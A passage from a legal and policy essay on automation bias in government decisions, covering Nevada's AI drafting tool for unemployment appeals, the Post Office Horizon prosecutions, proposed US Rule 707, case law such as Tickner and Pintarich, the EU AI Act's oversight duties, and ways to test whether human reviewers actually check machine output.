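The conclusion also is not about how many findings are wrong. Suppose that referees working alone make wrong findings in 50 of every 1,000 appeals, and that with a drafting tool and hurried review the number falls to 30. The tool has helped 20 people, but the other 30 have findings against them that no person properly considered, and a court will treat those findings as though a person had properly considered them.

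### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's drafting tool is a good test of this argument because the referee, the draft and the limits on the courts are all on the public record. The referee holds the hearing by video, and the software receives a transcript and the case documents. According to Gizmodo's 2024 article *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant material, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee signs the decision if they agree with it; otherwise they revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

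The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, says that referees keep full authority over every decision. How much they check is less clear, because officials have given very different review times. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the software took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it. In March 2026 the department estimated the review time at ten to thirty minutes.

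Stanfield also said that a hearing can last five hours. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript would run to about 45,000 words and take about three hours to read. A referee could read a sixth of it in thirty minutes, or a few pages in five minutes.

Stanfield answers that the referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for, which is a serious point in the tool's favour. Unlike a Kentucky bail judge, a Nevada referee has listened to the witnesses and may notice at once that the draft has confused two of them. But memory helps less when the file is 200 pages long, or when the hearing was three weeks ago and the referee has heard thirty cases since.

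The contract's 90 per cent threshold does not show whether the tool is better than the old system. A tool that only just passed would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 wrong rulings would go out, and if they caught 40, 60 would. Whether either result is an improvement depends on how often referees went wrong by themselves, which the threshold does not measure. The threshold also applies to the decision as a whole, so a draft that reached the right result from a wrong finding would count as correct.

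### Which mistakes a Nevada court can correct

Nevada has a Board of Review between the referee and the courts. The Board can change a referee's findings using the evidence already submitted, or it can call for more. But according to Public.Law's *NRS 612.515*, a party has a right to be heard by the Board only if the referee reversed or modified the agency's original determination. Otherwise the Board can decline the case.

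Under this rule, the factual findings in a mistaken draft are more likely to become final if the draft agrees with the agency. Suppose the agency denies a man benefits. If the tool drafts a ruling in his favour and the referee signs it, his former employer can appeal to the Board as of right. If the draft upholds the denial and the referee signs it, the man can only ask the Board to review the case.

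Court review is more limited. Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, the Board's findings of fact are conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and the court may decide only questions of law. Nevada's courts require "substantial evidence", which is roughly what a reasonable person could accept as adequate, according to a ruling on FindLaw. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, warned in Gizmodo that a court might therefore be unable to overturn a decision based on a fact the software had invented.

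Her warning applies to some errors more than others. If the draft refers to a warning letter that does not exist, no evidence supports the finding, and a court can set it aside once somebody points this out. Errors that have some evidence behind them are the most protected. If Ruth lived in Nevada, the wage database would support the $600 figure. She could argue that no reasonable person would rely on the database after reading her employer's letter, but that is much harder than showing that the figure is wrong.

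In testing, the department found that the tool had cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to use all the documents. Courts have full power to correct a mistake about the law, but an omission could go unnoticed in the findings of fact. Although the department says it has fixed both faults, claimants will find any new omission harder to undo than a wrong citation.

A claimant also has to suspect a problem before challenging it. The Nevada Independent opinion column that described the tool as in use said claimants could not opt out, and that it was unclear whether the department would tell them about it. Even claimants who are told may have trouble finding the source of an error. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has tested legal AI, told Gizmodo that it is hard to record how such a model reached a decision for later review.

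### What has happened since the rollout

The department announced success before it had launched the tool. In a 2025 award entry, it claimed that decisions took up to 75 per cent less time and that consistency between cases had "significantly improved". Route Fifty also described the tool as part of the normal process in May 2025. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department was only about to start using it, after poor accuracy had delayed the rollout. It quoted the department's director, Christopher Sewell, as saying that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The earlier figures probably came from trials or estimates.

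Stanfield also credited the project with clearing the appeals backlog, but most of the backlog was gone by the time the state bought the tool. In September 2024, the month after the state approved the contract, Sewell told Gizmodo that the backlog had fallen from more than 40,000 cases in 2023 to fewer than 5,000.

The department does not appear to have published any results since the rollout. The most useful figures would be the share of drafts that referees change and their reasons. The department should have these if it still investigates every disagreement, as Sewell said it would. The Nevada evidence shows that the law assigns findings to a referee and that courts defer to the result, but without these figures it does not show that referees adopt drafts without ascertaining the facts.

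The tool's design could make this harder to discover over time. The database includes earlier appeals, and referees' decisions will help refine the tool, according to the award entry. If rulings that referees signed without checking go into the database, later drafts may follow them. Those drafts will then seem to match the referees' own judgment when they actually match the tool's earlier drafts.

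### The English presumption that computers work

In Nevada, a machine's account gains protection indirectly, through a referee's signature, whereas English criminal law protects computer evidence openly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Anyone disputing a computer record therefore has to produce some reason to think the computer did not work, without the party relying on the record first having to show that it did.

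The rule used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer record unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, complained to the Law Commission, the body that recommends changes to the law. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office said that it might need its computerised accounts to prosecute the people who ran its branches, and that such cases could fail on technical requirements alone. The Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that the old common-law presumption then returned, so defendants again had to show that the computer had gone wrong.

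The Post Office began introducing a new accounting system, Horizon, in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and the subpostmaster in charge had to account for any shortfall. Suppose a customer paid in £2,000 and the software recorded the payment twice. Horizon would show that the branch should hold £4,000 from that customer, when it held only £2,000. The subpostmaster would appear to be £2,000 short, even though nobody had taken any money.

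Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on computer evidence, by the Law Gazette's count. The Post Office maintained that its Horizon computer system was "robust" until subpostmasters proved otherwise in a group lawsuit in 2019, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

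Courts presumed that Horizon was working properly, and its data was close to the only record of a subpostmaster's transactions. A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the error logs and engineers' reports that contained this evidence. She could offer only her word that she had not taken the missing money.

Sources disagree about how much the presumption itself contributed. Solicitors Journal treats the change in the law as decisive against the subpostmasters. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the website Post Office Scandal, reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption could still have mattered without being quoted. It relieved prosecutors of having to prove that the computer worked, so they had no reason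 to mention it, and a defence lawyer who assumed that the computer worked would not have mentioned it either.

The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters, though, because courts had applied it generously. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. A Post Office manager might have sincerely given similar evidence about Horizon. The Post Office also failed to disclose known faults to defendants, and a different presumption would not have fixed that.

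### Reform in England

Almost all evidence now passes through a computer, including text messages, bank records and camera footage. If the presumption were repealed outright and courts demanded proof of reliability for each item, they would get through very few trials. The government asked for views on reform between January and April 2025.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have ended the presumption in criminal cases and made prosecutors offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). When the Lords debated a revised version on 10 March 2026, supporters expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters,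 said this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place and that peers would have to return to it another time (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law in May as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026).

Procedural rules could still help if they gave defendants the information about the system that the subpostmasters lacked. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Requiring prosecutors to hand over a system's fault history early would make the presumption much easier to rebut, even if its wording never changed. It would do little good merely to invite defendants to explain their doubts, because they would first need to know about the fault.

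Findings based on old software can last for decades. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used Capture, a program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the first appeal against a Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal after the convicted person's death, and that the Post Office was opposing it. The government had already agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture, but only a court could set the conviction aside.

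### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts are considering the opposite approach for some machine evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires a party who calls an expert witness to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. A party might avoid this test by having an ordinary employee run a program and read out the answer, even though the employee could not explain how the program worked.

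The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a group of judges and lawyers who propose changes to the rules, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to pass the test in Rule 702 if the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

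Some commenters thought it too early for a rule because they saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already receiving such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. It revised the text and planned to study it further at its next meeting.

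The revised draft is stricter in some ways but covers fewer systems. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft now covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A facial-recognition match would qualify. A program that adds up a branch's accounts or divides a year's pay by 26 probably would not, although programs of this kind produced the false shortfalls in the Horizon affair and the false debts in the Robodebt affair.

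If the committee adopts Rule 707, a party who wants to use AI output will have to justify it. In the terms of the table above, the rule would keep AI output as one source among several and stop it from becoming a presumption. It would not affect draft findings, because it applies to evidence at trial in the federal courts and Nevada's referees work for a state agency. More fundamentally, nobody offers a draft ruling as evidence, so the tool's account of the facts would enter the decision as the referee's own words without having to pass a test of admissibility.

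### Clerks, experts and rubber stamps

Officials have always relied on other people's work. Judges sign opinions that their law clerks drafted, and benefit officers accept a doctor's report on an illness they could not diagnose themselves. If findings made this way are legitimate, it is hard to see why findings drafted by software should not be.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered findings that a trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft. The Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings are still the judge's and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. This weakens the claim that nobody granted the protection, because the Court knowingly granted it to human drafts in federal civil trials. It did so even though the drafter had an interest in the outcome, which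 Nevada's software does not have.

The software compares less favourably in other respects. The losing side in *Anderson* knew who had drafted the findings and had a chance to respond before the judge adopted them, whereas Nevada's claimants may not know that a draft exists. A judge can ask a clerk why the opinion leaves out a letter, and the clerk can check the file and give a reason. Software can generate an explanation too, but the referee would have to check the explanation as well as the draft. A careless clerk affects one judge's cases, while a fault in a state's only drafting tool can affect every appeal in the state.

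The American law professor Adam Samaha goes further and defends some rubber-stamping. An invented example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a referee has ten hours a week to check drafts, and each check takes half an hour. In appeals about whether a claimant filed on time, one draft in 500 is wrong. In appeals about why an employer dismissed someone, one in five is wrong. If checking always exposes an error, twenty checks on the dismissal drafts will catch about four errors, while twenty checks on the filing drafts will usually catch none. A referee who signs the filing drafts unread and checks only dismissal drafts will therefore protect more people than one who divides the time equally.

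Rubber-stamping drafts works only if the agency knows which ones are reliable, so someone has to have checked a sample of each kind. It also works best where mistakes are easy to reverse. If a referee signs a wrong draft, a claimant who can get a full rehearing by asking for one loses some time, but a claimant whose only remaining appeal is to a court that must accept the findings may lose the benefit for good. The case for rubber-stamping is therefore weakest in the appeals where courts will defer most to the result.

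Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a broader reply. In *Regulating by Robot*, a 2017 article with David Lehr, he argued that existing American law, including its rules on delegating power, fair procedure, discrimination and giving reasons, can absorb government use of machine learning. Agencies have long relied on instruments and statistical models that few officials fully understand, and courts have reviewed the results without a separate body of law for each one. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than people, the due-process test that weighs the risk of error may even favour using it.

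Coglianese may well be right that agencies can use such tools lawfully. The argument about draft findings is compatible with that view, because it concerns how much deference the results deserve when the official has not personally considered the evidence. Existing law contains ways to reduce that deference. Nevada's Board of Review, for example, can take up any referee's decision on its own initiative within 11 days of its mailing and can order new evidence. It could use this power to re-examine a random selection of rulings that began as software drafts, without a new statute and without waiting for a claimant to notice a mistake.

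## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

If Ruth discovers that her referee signed the draft ruling without opening her file, she has an argument that does not depend on proving what she earned in the second fortnight. Courts usually defer to findings of fact, but a court might set this ruling aside if the law required the referee to weigh the evidence personally.

Very few laws mention automation bias, so claimants must mostly use older rules that judges developed for officials who relied too heavily on advisers or fixed policies. Kazim and Tomlinson identified several such rules in 2023 and noted that courts had not yet applied them to automation bias. In November 2025, Sales was still discussing how courts might do so. Of the four cases below, only *Pintarich* concerned computer output.

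| The official must | Leading case | What Ruth could argue | Use against automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the material personally | *Tickner v Chapman* (Australia) | The referee read the draft and not her evidence | Proposed |
| Keep an open mind when using discretion | *Lavender* (England) | The referee does whatever the software recommends | Proposed |
| Take reasonable steps to find out the facts | *Tameside* (England) | The referee never asked whether she had worked the whole quarter | Proposed |
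| Reach a conclusion in their own mind | *Pintarich* (Australia) | Nobody decided her case | Applied to a computer-generated letter |

### Reading the evidence or a summary of it

In *Tickner v Chapman*, First Nations women opposed a development on land they considered sacred, but did not want to disclose their reasons publicly. A statute required the Australian government minister to consider what people had told him about the site, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had not done his duty. Staff could help him learn what the documents contained, but he had to know the facts and arguments himself before evaluating them. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of the material.

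Pasquale argues that the same objection applies to Nevada's software drafts. He does not expect officials to read everything. In a later Australian case with more than 700 pages of submissions, he thinks it would be enough for a minister to consider the core arguments and any supporting points that could decide the matter. This limit is sensible, but an official who has read only a summary cannot tell whether it left out one of those points.

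The Home Office's asylum interview summaries would be a good test of the principle, although *Tickner* does not bind English courts. The Home Office has said that caseworkers must still review the full transcript. A caseworker who does so would satisfy even Justice Kiefel, but would save little reading time. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found no clear public guidance telling caseworkers to read all the original material. The Home Office does not show applicants the summary or tell them that one exists, so they cannot correct it.

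The lawyers also asked why the tool writes summaries at all. Software could instead index the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words. The opinion accepts that AI can lawfully assist with asylum claims. However, it argues that human rights law requires a rigorous assessment before the state returns anyone to a country where they may face torture, and that summaries which hide important facts could prevent this assessment unless there are adequate safeguards.

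### Advice, dictation and inquiry

English officials may take advice, but under *Lavender* they may not let the adviser dictate the decision. In another case, a Home Secretary broke the law by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. An official may also follow a general policy, as long as they will listen to anyone who says their case is different. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who follows an automated tool without reflection may break these rules, which lawyers together call the rule against fettering discretion.

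The rule concerns discretion, so it covers only part of Ruth's case. It would apply if the referee always accepted the software's advice on whether to waive repayment. It fits the $600 badly, because how much Ruth earned is a question of fact. Showing that an official often agrees with a tool is not enough to prove a breach. Sales points out that courts increasingly accept the benefits of applying a policy consistently, which software does well.

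*Tameside* is more useful when the facts are disputed. It requires an official to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. Ruth would argue that one question to her employer would have exposed the error. The agency would reply that its wage database is usually right and that a busy referee could reasonably rely on it.

Sales suggests that courts could extend this duty to the choice of tool, requiring a public authority to make reasonable inquiries into the risk of bias in a system before using it. If courts applied the same reasoning to ordinary errors, Ruth would have a stronger argument. Her referee might be excused for not knowing how the software divides wages, but the agency could have tested how the software affects people who lose a job mid-quarter.

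The legal rule against biased decision-makers is less promising. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that a court needs strong evidence that the official had a closed mind before it will find actual bias. Such evidence might exist if an official knew that a tool was biased and relied on it anyway. A referee who innocently trusts a faulty wage figure has not prejudged Ruth's case in this sense.

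### The tax letter that nobody read

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. A tax officer typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and it eventually cancelled only part of the interest.

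In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. A tax officer testified that he had not read the letter to Pintarich before it went out and had not made any decision about the interest on his tax debt. The two judges agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter but ruled against him because the officer had decided to give him more time to pay and had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest.

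Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now make decisions, sometimes without any human thought. In his view, the court should have considered whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had privately intended.

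The majority's approach could help Ruth, because she could argue that a referee who signed an unread draft had made no decision. But it could also hurt a claimant whose unread draft was favourable, as it hurt Pintarich. Justice Kerr's approach seems fairer, because people can see what a letter says but not what the officer was thinking. Ruth would still have a remedy under it, since a court can set aside a decision that an official made unlawfully.

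The majority's approach may also encourage agencies to remove people from the process. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, a claimant can usually challenge only a "decision". Huggins warns that if a decision requires human thought, an agency might avoid review by fully automating its discretionary decisions. Some Australian statutes reduce this risk by treating a computer's decision as the responsible officer's own. The judges said they were interpreting one tax power, and it is open to argument how far their reasoning extends to other powers.

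### Who answers for the output

In more recent rulings, courts have mostly refused to let governments blame automated systems for their decisions. In May 2026 an American judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it ended humanities grants. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the court noted that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". RedState's *Judge Blasts Use of ChatGPT in Federal Grant Purge* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

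In an English case, prosecutors had cited nonexistent court decisions in an extradition appeal. They accepted that generative AI had probably invented the decisions, but attributed the mistake to a lawyer who had not checked the citations. The court emphasised that prosecutors cannot delegate responsibility for their decisions, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* reports that New Zealand's Court of Appeal similarly held the Ministry of Justice responsible for the accuracy of its automated case system. The man who had challenged his criminal record still lost, because the dispute no longer had any practical effect.

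Holding the government responsible for a tool's output makes it unnecessary to determine what an official was thinking. This works well when the output is unlawful on its face, as when software selects grants by an unconstitutional criterion. It helps Ruth less, because if the $600 is the agency's own finding, she can hold the agency responsible for it, but a court may also defer to it as it would to any other finding.

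American claimants have fewer ways to challenge an official's inattention. Pasquale notes that the United States has no equivalent of the rule against fettering discretion. Courts there focus on whether an agency can give a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts to the result. A language model can write such an explanation in seconds, even if no one at the agency has thought about the case.

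### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law treats a decision differently depending on how much the machine influenced it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. On a narrow reading, an agency could avoid the rule by having an official sign each decision.

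The EU's Court of Justice rejected such a narrow reading in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced the score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the court's test in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a score can itself be an automated decision if the final decision rests decisively on it, even if the person deciding has real power to choose differently.

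The SCHUFA judgment could apply to many tools that leave the final decision to an official. Polish job counsellors, for example, could change their profiling tool's results but rarely did. A court applying the SCHUFA test to a similar tool could find that the software had made the decision, without finding any counsellor careless. The agency could respond that counsellors influenced the result through the answers they entered.

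The test does not distinguish excessive reliance from justified reliance. Lenders might follow a score closely because it is very accurate, and their decisions would still rest on it. The SCHUFA judgment therefore protects people from decisions in which a machine has too large a role, whereas automation bias involves trusting a machine more than the evidence supports. It is less clear how the test applies to a fact such as the $600, because SCHUFA's score was a prediction. Ruth would have a good argument if the agency demanded repayment whenever its wage figure conflicted with a claimant's forms.

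In 2025, the UK adopted a test that depends on whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful. The government's AI Playbook, guidance for departments published in February 2025, also calls for "meaningful human control at the right stage". Open Rights Group's lawyers read this as ruling out a person who rubber-stamps decisions.

Sales suggests that, in judicial review, an official might have to show that they exercised real oversight, considered all the relevant data, and had the authority and competence to change the decision before a court accepts their use of a tool as lawful. An official whose supervisor reverses every override would arguably lack that authority, even if they had read the file carefully. A referee who had full authority but only five minutes for a 200-page file would have trouble showing that they had considered the data.

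### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in asylum, criminal justice and public services. The provider, which develops the system, must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and observe that automation bias is the only one the Act names.

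Their main criticism is that the Act gives this duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the parties that should have it. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls staffing, training and the daily target. If a provider adds a warning about automation bias to its login page and an agency then gives each official 40 drafts a day, the officials may be aware of the bias but have no time to check the drafts.

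Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also make staff aware of it. They also read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because it says people must be able to oversee the system effectively. The login warning would not be enough on that reading. A court could accept this interpretation, but providers have an obvious reason to prefer one that is cheaper to comply with.

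The flight-simulator research supports the criticism, because teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A duty to make officials aware of the bias may have the same limited effect.

The Act also doesn't address the opposite mistake, which is rejecting a system's output too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers could protect themselves by designing systems that encourage this. Lawmakers may have thought it better for a person to be wrong than for a machine to take over. But these errors also harm people, as when the bail judges in the American research overruled an algorithm and mostly made worse decisions.

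Article 14 does not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that its product is not high-risk because, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority has to approve this decision before the product goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption does not account for the possibility that a tool meant only to support officials may still influence them too much.

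### When oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

These rules assume that an attentive person can correct the tool. The American scholar Ben Green argued in a 2022 article that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise tools that people cannot correct.

For example, an agency's lawyers might worry that a fraud score is unreliable, and its managers might reassure them that an official will review every case. But if the official sees only the word "high" and not the data or calculation behind it, they can't find a mistake. Because of the promised review, the agency buys a tool it might otherwise have rejected, and it can blame the official when the tool fails.

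Officials who could correct a tool may also choose not to. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) lists targets, missing information and deference to mathematics among the reasons.

One reply is that people sometimes correct their tools, as Allegheny County's hotline staff did when a glitch produced wrong risk scores. Whether review works therefore depends on the tool and the office. Review could be valuable for the child-protection score but worthless for the fraud score.

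Another reply is that if the law stopped requiring human oversight, some agencies might abandon their worst tools, but others would use theirs without it. Ruth would then lose the referee who might have read her employer's letter. This is a good reason to keep the referee, but not to treat having one as proof that the tool is safe.

Green's argument is much weaker against a rule that requires evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best way to deal with automation bias might be to test oversight arrangements by experiment, though they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards under the AI Act at least refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard would answer Green's argument only if it required agencies to stop using a tool when they found that their staff could not correct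 it.

### Proving that nobody thought about it

The court in *Pintarich* learned from the officer himself that he had not read the letter. His admission helped his employer, which wanted to escape the letter's terms. Ruth's referee would have the opposite incentive, since admitting that they had not read the file could lose the agency the case. An English claimant could also rarely cross-examine the official, because judicial review relies on written evidence.

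A court can sometimes decide a case without asking whether the official trusted the software too much. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that if a decision ignores something the official had to consider, the claimant can rely on the omission without explaining what caused it. If the ruling never mentions the employer's letter, Ruth does not have to prove why her referee left it out.

Language models could make this route less useful, because the better the drafting software, the harder it would be to detect inattention from the written reasons. A draft might state that the referee had considered the employer's letter and preferred the wage record. If the referee signed it without reading either the draft or the letter, the ruling would look the same as one from a referee who had weighed the letter against the wage record.

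A court can learn more from patterns across many cases. In the invented fraud example, the software flagged 650 claims, of which 160 were fraudulent. If officials penalised 640 of the people it flagged, at least 480 of those people were honest. That would be strong evidence that officials were giving the flag too much weight. But a court could draw this conclusion only if someone had independently investigated the flagged claims, and it still would not know what Ruth's own referee had done.

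Courts may also be reluctant to use such statistics. Sales describes a UK Supreme Court ruling that a court should not find a policy unlawful merely because it creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. It must instead ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether the policy will clearly lead them to deal unlawfully with an identifiable number of cases. The Supreme Court also warned that judges are poorly equipped to analyse statistics. A policy of giving referees software drafts would probably pass this test, since a referee can read the file and correct the draft.

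Laux and Ruschemeier see similar difficulties under the AI Act. A single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and an experiment that recreates an official's working conditions would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine what the agency told its staff and how quickly officials approved each case. Even an expert may be unable to say what the right result was, because most legal disputes have no established correct answer.

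Claimants also have to find out whether an official used a tool. In December 2023, Tom Elsbury, who runs a business that advises on tax relief, asked the UK tax authority for details of its use of language models. The authority said it held the information but would not release it. A tribunal later ordered it to provide details, according to Linklaters' *UK's HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI*. Someone challenging a decision in the English courts normally has to apply promptly and within three months, so the deadline could pass during a long dispute over information.

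Sales proposes that the public authority should do more of the explaining. It already has to give the court a full and honest account of the relevant facts, and he thinks this duty should begin before a claim starts when the challenge concerns an automated system. Courts could also extend the time limit. If there are signs that a system has a wider fault, he suggests that the authority should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. Under that approach, Ruth would only need to point to signs of a fault, such as several other claimants with the same impossible earnings, and the agency would have to account for its figures.

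## Telling real review from approval without checking

A court that asks whether Ruth's referee considered her evidence has little to examine except the signed ruling. The agency can test its referees across hundreds of cases, but it first has to decide what to test for.

Review is real if its outcome depends on the facts of the case and not only on the tool's output. Suppose the software reports $600 in earnings for the same fortnight in two files. One file contains an employer's letter showing that the job had already ended, and the other contains payslips that add up to $600. A referee who would approve the figure in both, whatever the evidence, is not reviewing it, even after spending an hour on the files. A referee who reads the letter, suspects a forgery and keeps the $600 has reviewed the figure, even if the letter turns out to be authentic.

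### Why agreement rates cannot measure review

How often people agree with a tool is a poor measure of how well they review its output, but it is easy to collect because software records it automatically. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. On that measure, someone who agrees with a correct recommendation looks more biased than someone who rejects it.

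Suppose a tool decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer approves every decision. Another reverses 50 at random. About one in twenty of those will be errors, so this reviewer corrects two or three and makes the rest wrong. A third also reverses 50, but corrects 40 errors and wrongly reverses only 10 right answers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers reversed | Agreement with the tool | Wrong outcomes |
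|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
| Random | About 2.5 | About 47.5 | 95% | About 95 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer have the same agreement rate, but the careful one removes more than half of the errors while the random one nearly doubles them. A sudden change in the rate can still be a useful warning. If overrides fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent in a month and neither the tool nor the mix of cases has changed, a manager should find out what has changed in the office.

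Experiments can use a better measure, which is how often a person who first judged a case correctly switches to the machine's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this measure from the 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure requires a recorded first judgement and a known right answer, and a benefits office usually has neither.

An agency could fill in a checklist instead of measuring how well its reviewers perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible questions, such as whether the agency has made the reviewer aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. An agency can tick that box without learning whether its reviewers catch any errors. The alternative is to test the reviewers, which takes people trained in research methods. The results may not hold in another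 office, or in the same office after a software update.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put wrong outputs in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. The agency must also include correct outputs and count how many of those they reverse, or a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

The result depends heavily on which errors the agency plants. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. An agency that planted only typing errors would therefore overestimate how well its officials review. Ruth's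 $600 is the harder kind of error, because the arithmetic is correct but rests on a wrong assumption.

Planting errors in live cases could also hurt claimants. If a referee misses a planted error and the agency fails to withdraw it in time, a claimant loses money because of a test. Even if the test goes as planned, the claimant may wait longer. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this does not affect individuals or worsen the reviewers' performance.

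Copies of closed files and invented cases both avoid the danger to claimants. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, used invented patients and recommends that institutions do the same to test staff safely before a tool goes live. But a referee who recognises a test will probably read more carefully than usual.

If a proper check takes 25 minutes, testing referees on 50 files takes about 21 hours. Even then, the test gives only a rough estimate of how often they catch errors. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent.

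### Second decisions, clicks and appeals

A second official can decide a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output or the first ruling. A medical experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), similarly gave each clinician four cases and withheld the AI's advice on one, chosen at random, which showed what clinicians decided unaided.

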